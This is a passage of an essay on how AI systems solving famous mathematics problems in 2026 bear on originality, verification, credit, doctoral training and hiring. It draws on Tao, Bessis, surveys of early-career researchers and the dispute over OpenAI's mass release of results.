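Humans also make discoveries by recombining existing ideas. Darwin drew on Malthus's account of population growth and his own knowledge of animal breeding to develop his theory of natural selection. Williams quotes a March interview in which Tao explained that mathematicians have prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expected a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Such a connection is a recombination, and nobody would have thought less of a human for finding one.

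The Riemann proof may be a recombination of existing ideas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador says that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares it to Deep Blue, which won at chess by searching further ahead than any human could. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated his analysis automatically. If he is right, though, large-scale recombination was enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics.

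Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance over several months. That may well be true, but it affects who deserves credit for the proof, not whether the proof is new. Two days after the release, Marcus also wrote that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof, but others soon extended its method.

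The objection is still a good reason to search the literature before calling a result new. Jedlička reports that the chemist Derek Lowe criticised one of Co-Scientist's suggestions about leukaemia. The system's developers presented the suggestion as novel, but according to Lowe, researchers had already investigated the same approach and the developers did not cite them.

### Questions and concepts

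Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring what an existing way of thinking allows, and transforming that way of thinking so that previously impossible ideas become possible. A defender of human originality can concede that AI does the first two but argue that the greatest advances come from the third.

Jedlička takes roughly this position. He finds that AI has not produced a discovery that changed a paradigm, Kuhn's word for the shared theories, methods and standards that guide research in a field. Its greatest successes have mostly been solutions to specific problems that people had already posed. He wrote before the results of September to November, but those fit the description too, since the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. AlphaFold has also brought a substantial benefit without changing what biologists think a protein is. John Jumper,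 one of its creators, estimates that it has made structural biology 5 to 10 per cent more efficient, though he has no systematic data for this.

In mathematics, the argument is often about definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls one of his best theorems "shockingly easy to prove", since the proof took only a few pages once he had the preliminaries right. If that is typical of good mathematics, the hard part is finding the right concepts, and a machine that proves theorems has skipped it. Alpöge himself has remarked that difficulty is a sign that our concepts are wrong. The enormous length of the Riemann proof might then mean that Claude reached the answer by brute force, using concepts that don't fit the problem well. But the proof was less difficult than its length suggests, because most of the original code only rebuilt existing mathematics.

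People may also be better at judging which speculations to pursue. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the number theorist Ken Ono suggests that mathematicians also "hallucinate" when they reach beyond what is established, but he thinks that, unlike AI, they have learned to tell a promising hallucination from a dead end.

However, computer programs have been producing conjectures for decades, and mathematicians have taken some of them seriously. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that made conjectures about networks. One was that the average distance between two points, counted in links, is never larger than the size of the largest set of points in which no two are directly linked. Fan Chung, a leading mathematician, thought this worth proving and published a proof in 1988.

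Machine-made definitions have a weaker record. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR defined what he called refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton published a paper on these numbers, but it turned out that two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990.

Sometimes people develop a concept from a clue that a machine found. In 2021, DeepMind trained a neural network that predicted an algebraic property of knots from geometric measurements far better than chance. Analysis of the network showed which measurements mattered most. The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby then combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and proved a theorem relating it to the algebraic property.

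Language models have done a little more by themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude, asked in August 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, failed but produced another result about the zeta function that nobody had requested. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers. The result came from work on a question people had set, so it shows only a limited ability to find new questions. The strange code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a new mathematical object, which is closer to a new concept, but it was also created to answer an old question.

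Better evidence would be mathematicians adopting a language model's definition because it makes other problems easier. None of the famous results of 2026 is such a definition. It may be too early to expect one, because the systems that produced those results are very new and a definition can take years to spread.

People might also fail to recognise a new concept. Jedlička mentions Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance biologists ignored for more than thirty years. If an AI system proposed an equally unfamiliar idea, researchers might dismiss it as a hallucination, particularly if it came with thousands of real hallucinations. A proof checker wouldn't help, because it can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition but not that the definition is a good one.

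This objection has the most support of the four, but it doesn't rule out AI results as knowledge. Kuhn called most human research "normal science" because it solves puzzles within a paradigm that researchers already accept. A chemist who measures the strength of a new bond has learned something, even though chemistry's concepts stay the same.

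## What human research is for when machines contribute

If a machine could measure that bond sooner and more accurately, the chemist might wonder why anyone should learn to do it. Mathematicians are already asking this about their own work. Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the number theorist Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. He warned that they might be entering a profession that no longer existed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The angry audience kept interrupting him with questions.

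Whether Ono turns out to be right depends partly on what people want from research. Research produces results and helps people understand them. Researchers also choose questions, check claims and train their successors, and many love the work for its own sake. Faster machines affect each of these differently.

### Results

Someone who only needs an answer has little reason to care who found it. A patient wants a drug that works, whether it came from a chemist or a computer.

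In mathematics, people are quickly ceasing to be the main source of answers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, people solved about three a year, none with AI. In 2026, there were thirteen claimed solutions by the end of November, all involving AI. Companies aim at famous problems, so the count probably exaggerates AI's share of mathematics as a whole. But Scott Aaronson, quoted in Quanta Magazine, no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

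Human ideas still go into many of these results. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes one from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick was to replace a geometric space with a layered object from another field. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". A new technique may be worth more than before, because a machine can try it on every open problem. That advantage will last only as long as people invent techniques that machines don't.

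People may also want to keep producing results so that they don't depend on a few companies. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) points out that the big AI companies get their results from internal models that only their employees can fully use. It warns that universities could come to rely on these companies and struggle to do research that doesn't serve the companies' financial interests. This is a serious worry, though publicly owned AI would address it at least as well as human theorem-proving would.

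### From proof to textbook

Tao starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps correcting it until he has a process with five stages:

1. Generation: a person or a machine finds a proof.
2. Verification: someone confirms that it is correct. Without this stage, the goal would reward the false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians have long received by email.
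3. Exposition: the authors explain the proof clearly enough for others to follow.
4. Acceptance: referees and colleagues digest the result and start to use it in their own work.
5. Canonicalization: mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", and put it in the textbooks.

The first stage used to be the hardest, so journals, prizes and careers rewarded it. Tao argues that AI is replacing this "proof scarcity" with "proof abundance". He expects machines to produce proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs to arrive faster than anyone can write them up, referee them or work them into a theory. He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising.

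The later stages then limit progress, like Narayanan and Kapoor's tollbooth, so improving them becomes more valuable, but only while they remain slow. Tao expects AI to become much better at exposition. He thinks acceptance can't be automated in the same way because it depends on other people, and that canonicalization will resist automation longest because it needs broad agreement.

The evidence since he wrote in August is mixed. Within weeks, AI helped mathematicians shorten the Landau–Siegel proof to three pages and helped Anthropic rewrite the Riemann code. This covers a large part of exposition and some of canonicalization. Agreeing on which version belongs in a textbook will probably take much longer.

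Tao illustrates his warning about over-polished proofs with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through Bourgain's papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he began to seek them out. An AI rewrite that removed every difficulty might have taught him less.

Tao was an exceptionally able reader, though, and others may have given up on reading Bourgain. He wants to keep only the difficulties that show where the mathematics is hard, not the typos and poor organisation. A good explainer could keep the useful difficulties by marking the hard steps and describing the false starts. Tao says current AI systems are opaque about how they solved a problem, so for now human authors are better placed to do this.

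### Did mathematicians move the goalposts?

If the goal is understanding, a correct answer can still disappoint. Kevin Buzzard repeats an example from Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). An elliptic curve is a certain kind of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they gave a geometric explanation. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations, and Scholze said, "We didn't *learn* anything really".

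Critics on social media suspect that mathematicians began to praise understanding only when machines started to beat them at proving theorems. Buzzard replies that experts have known for decades that prize-winning results also bring new understanding. But the critics have some evidence from Bessis, who quotes G. H. Hardy's claim that exposition "is work for second-rate minds" and says this attitude still determines who gets the best jobs.

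Bessis explains well how both can be true. Mathematicians valued new concepts but rewarded theorems, because a theorem is much easier to judge. This worked because, as Tao says, people could seldom solve a hard problem without inventing something along the way. Bessis's reputation rests on solving a classical problem, but he thinks the definition that made the solution possible was the better work. Once a machine can solve a big conjecture without a new concept, rewarding theorems is no longer a reliable way to reward new concepts.

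The same reward system can discourage people from explaining a machine's result. In early 2026, the company Math Inc. used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres into Lean. Volunteers had been working on their own version for years. The company's 200,000 lines were so hard to reuse that nobody could sensibly add them to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Math Inc. had already taken the credit for being first, and Bessis says no credit was left for anyone who cleaned up the code.

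The Riemann proof went better because Anthropic's staff released a readable edition within days. The theorem was famous and the staff had a company's resources, advantages that most results lack.

In April, Bessis imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis "a year from now" with two million lines of Lean that nobody understood. He feared that mathematicians would look like sore losers if they waited until then to say that theorems had never been the point. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, but it happened seven months later and took 17 million lines.

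### Choosing questions

Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, reports the view of the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions. The famous successes of 2026 fit this view, because people had posed nearly all of the problems. If answers become easier to get, a good question becomes more valuable because it is more likely to be answered.

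How much is left to ask depends on what counts as progress. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes a "checklist model", in which mathematics advances by settling a list of major problems, from a "generative encounter model", in which it is open-ended and tied to human purposes. A machine could work through a checklist, but on the second model no list is final, because people keep wanting to know new things.

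Lehalle makes a similar point about ordinary papers. In most of them, the authors choose an angle and argue that it is worth taking, rather than settling a question that everyone already considered important. For example, one can prove Pythagoras's theorem by cutting up and rearranging areas or by comparing similar triangles, and the two proofs suggest different things to try next. When Lehalle submitted two of his own papers, he and the journals mainly discussed whether to split one in two and which mathematical language the other should use. Nobody questioned whether the proofs were correct. A machine-checked proof without a paper leaves out this discussion of angle, structure and language.

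He goes further and argues that a machine can't find important new problems, because that requires awareness of what it hasn't already modelled. This is convincing for a device that only checks whether a formal statement is true, but much less so for a language model, which has also been trained on physics papers, engineering manuals and criticism of both. Current systems seldom produce good new questions, but that could change.

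The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns of a more immediate danger, that researchers may favour problems because AI can handle them rather than for their depth. A young mathematician who needs results quickly would have a strong reason to do so.

### Checking machines

Faster machines create more work for the people who check their results. Tao reports that the Erdős problems website already held dozens of AI-generated proofs in August. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and some submitters admitted they weren't qualified to judge.

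Lean removes much of this work, but only for results that come with a Lean proof. Pagel says just under half of OpenAI's results in 2026 had one.

AI can help here too, as it did when mathematicians found the fatal step in Alessandro Masullo's manuscript. Tao accepts that journals could use it to filter out submissions with missing citations or incoherent explanations, but he doesn't think it can replace human referees. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, says that responsibility for understanding and judging a result has to "remain human". A machine may become better than people at checking results, but it can't take responsibility for them, because nobody can dismiss it or ask it to make amends if its mistake affects a hospital or a bridge.

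People can take that responsibility seriously only if they are able to disagree with the machine. That ability takes years of practice at research, including the tasks that machines do better.

### Training people

Beginners learn by solving small problems, which are also the easiest for a machine to solve. A student can still learn from a problem that AI has solved, but can't publish the solution as new. Doctoral programmes have relied on the same project to train the student and to produce new, publishable results.

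*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. One respondent asked senior mathematicians to give students suitable small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's first paper came from doing simple but tedious calculations for an older student, who became a mentor. If an AI had done the calculations, no one would have learned anything from the work.

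In the same survey, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey spread by email and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents weren't asked how much less likely they were to stay, or whether AI was the reason. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, so the mood may be worse now. If some of them leave, there will be fewer people to understand and check the machines' results.

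Tao wants to restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians, because "the goal of training a mathematician is not achieved by producing correct homework". By the same reasoning, a university can't judge its teaching by the quality of what students hand in.

### The activity, the achievement and chess

Many mathematicians would miss the work itself. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes the pleasure of staring at a blank sheet of paper and trying to grasp abstract concepts, and suggests that no one would stay in the profession without enjoying the process. A respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had written up some proofs that AI discovered and said "I am not proud of them", although the papers were nice and looked good on a CV.

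Bessis rejects the common comparison between mathematics and chess, which people still play although computers have beaten the best players since 1997. An optimist can conclude from chess that mathematics will survive too, and a pessimist that it will survive only as a hobby. Bessis argues that chess is a finite game with an opponent and, in principle, a best strategy, whereas mathematics has no opponent and helps people make sense of the world. He also points out that people go to the gym although industrial robots are far stronger.

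The comparison works well for research as an activity. A club player can enjoy playing even though a phone would win, just as a student can enjoy finding a proof that a phone could supply. Strong players also learn from computers by studying their moves and borrowing their ideas, much as Bryce Kerr questions a model until he understands its proof.

The comparison with chess works poorly for the achievement of being first. Two grandmasters can play a new game however good computers are, but once a machine has solved an open problem, nobody else can be the first to solve it. Thompson (2026) reports in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said after OpenAI's October release, "They have annihilated my field of research".

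Mathematics also differs from chess in how it can be funded. Professional chess players can earn a living partly because spectators enjoy watching people compete, but few people would pay to watch a mathematician work. If enjoyment were the only reason left for people to do mathematics, it would need the kind of support that poetry gets.

Chess players may prepare with a computer but may not consult one during a game. A mathematics department could adopt a similar rule, allowing AI in research and then examining the researcher without it.

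### Who may solve an open problem?

Mathematicians have argued about the companies' behaviour as well as the technology. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It had asked a group of senior mathematicians how to release the results. According to Xena, the group replied on 29 September that it did "not endorse this practice" and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, release their results responsibly, and help pay for people to understand them. OpenAI published hundreds of results a week later.

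The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work, objected the next day. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", it wrote (AHM, 2026). The association accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's main request, denied that the release advances mathematics, and called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power".

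Aaronson finds the idea that companies should leave open problems alone "totally untenable", for three reasons. It serves some mathematicians' careers, with no argument that it serves the public. It breaks the principle that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem. It is unenforceable, because anyone with a subscription will soon have similar tools. He compares the association's complaint to Hardy objecting that nobody had asked Ramanujan for his strange new identities.

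Aaronson is right about who may solve a problem. Many of the results were new and correct, and some were important, so it is hard to agree that the release didn't advance mathematics. But his principle doesn't settle how a company should publish. Unlike Ramanujan, the company posted 700 files in one day and left everyone else to find out which ones mattered. The association is right to complain about this, and Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better. Funding people to explain the results, as the advisory group asked, would address much of the complaint without restricting who may prove them.

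Other mathematicians have tried to agree on rules. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) was already describing a transformation in March. Its co-author Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, had asked years earlier how automation might change what mathematicians value. This is now a practical question, because people often treat a problem's difficulty as a sign of its importance and will need another sign if a machine can solve the problem overnight.

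Two of Venkatesh's co-authors also helped write the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a 2025 conference of about 60 people and appeared in June. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and credit only humans. It asks funders to support public laboratories independent of industry, and it tells governments, "Don't believe the hype". That advice has held up poorly in mathematics, though companies still have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

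In October, Ben Green and Jon Keating brought mathematicians together at the Royal Society in London. Number 10's blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) quotes a report that more than 300 people took part, and Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* adds that over 750 watched online. Green, who had already used AI to simplify a proof, opened by saying that there was potential for a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat".

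### Will human judgement stay valuable?

Outside mathematics, the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl (2026) argue that human judgement remains a complement to AI, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink.

Suppose one candidate drug in a hundred works and a laboratory can test 50 a year. If chemists think of only 50, the laboratory tests them all and finds half a working drug a year on average. Now suppose an AI proposes 1,000, of which 10 work. Testing 50 at random still finds only half a drug a year. But a scientist who can rule out 80 per cent of the failures, without losing any drug that works, cuts the list to 208, and testing 50 of those finds 2.4 drugs on average. The scientist's judgement now adds almost two drugs a year, whereas it added none when the laboratory could test every candidate.

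Human judgement can stay valuable even if AI learns to judge just as well, provided that people don't simply learn to think like the machine. If the AI rules out the same failures as the scientist, the scientist again adds nothing. But if they are equally good and their mistakes are independent, only about 40 failures get past both of them, and the laboratory can test everything that is left and find all ten drugs.

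This is only an illustration, and a much better machine would leave people with little to add. AI already explains proofs to specialists and has helped rewrite its own, which suggests it can take over the later stages of mathematics. Bessis thinks machines will probably surpass people eventually in every part of mathematical creativity, though he wrote in April that current trends did not lead straight there, and he declined to say when it might happen. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are hopeful about the profession, but concede in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI may become better at choosing questions too. Logan Graves, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks the era of human mathematicians is ending and that they will live on as something like priests and then monks.

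Etingof and Gerovitch answer that mathematics is also part of human culture, and that only people can keep it that way. However well a machine explains a theorem, someone still has to understand it. That is a strong reason for people to keep learning mathematics but a weaker reason to employ them as researchers, because a person can understand a theorem without having discovered anything.

They add practical reasons to expect jobs to survive. Students still want human teachers, although free lectures have been online for years. Donors have endowed many positions specifically for mathematics, and universities can't easily spend that money on anything else. These are better reasons to keep existing posts than to create new ones.

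### Credit, jobs and doctorates

Most proposals for reform assume that human judgement and understanding will stay valuable. Etingof and Gerovitch want to end the "ownership culture" in which mathematicians build careers on being first to prove theorems. They would judge people more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and less on papers alone. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) similarly questions why a hiring committee would want someone who doesn't add to human understanding, and notes that the coming hiring seasons will show whether committees share that view.

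*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) proposes replacing authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who showed that they understood a result as well as an author should could claim a share in it, even years after publication, and journals would decide who qualified. This would reward people for mastering a long machine proof, which the present system hardly does. But journals that can't find enough referees would have to examine people as well as papers, and famous theorems would probably attract far more claimants than the theorems that most need explaining.

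The Leiden rule that only humans receive credit also has a drawback. A machine can't take responsibility for an error, so it makes sense not to list it as an author. But readers should be able to find out if the main idea came from the machine, or they will misjudge both the author and the machine. The declaration's disclosure rule can solve this if authors say who or what contributed each idea, as well as which program they used.

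If hiring committees keep counting papers, AI could make competition for jobs less fair. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues feared a class struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Of the 181 respondents who reported how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62 per cent paid at least part of the cost themselves. Another respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI usage and a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year. An administrator who wanted only theorems might choose the AI, but would then have nobody to explain the theorems or teach students.

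The best policy therefore depends on which view of human research turns out to be right.

| | AI will also explain results and choose questions | Human judgement and understanding stay valuable | The activity is worthwhile in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Keep an accurate record of what people and machines did | Reward good questions, checks and explanations as well as discoveries | Recognise work that people did without AI |
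| Hiring | Employ mainly teachers and people who put results to use | Choose people who can explain and defend research in person | Choose people for their own work, as a music school does |
| Funding | Pay for computing and experiments | Pay for digestion, checking and independent AI laboratories | Compete with the arts for support |
| Doctoral training | Offer a demanding general education | Practise without AI first, then do research with it | Let students choose research without AI |

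Universities have to decide how many mathematicians to train before they know whether human judgement will still matter, because a doctorate takes years and AI changes within months. Training too few would be the worse mistake. Surplus graduates will probably find other work, as mathematicians leaving academia usually have. But if human judgement does turn out to matter, universities can't quickly replace the missing specialists, and some of the people who could have taught the next group will have retired.
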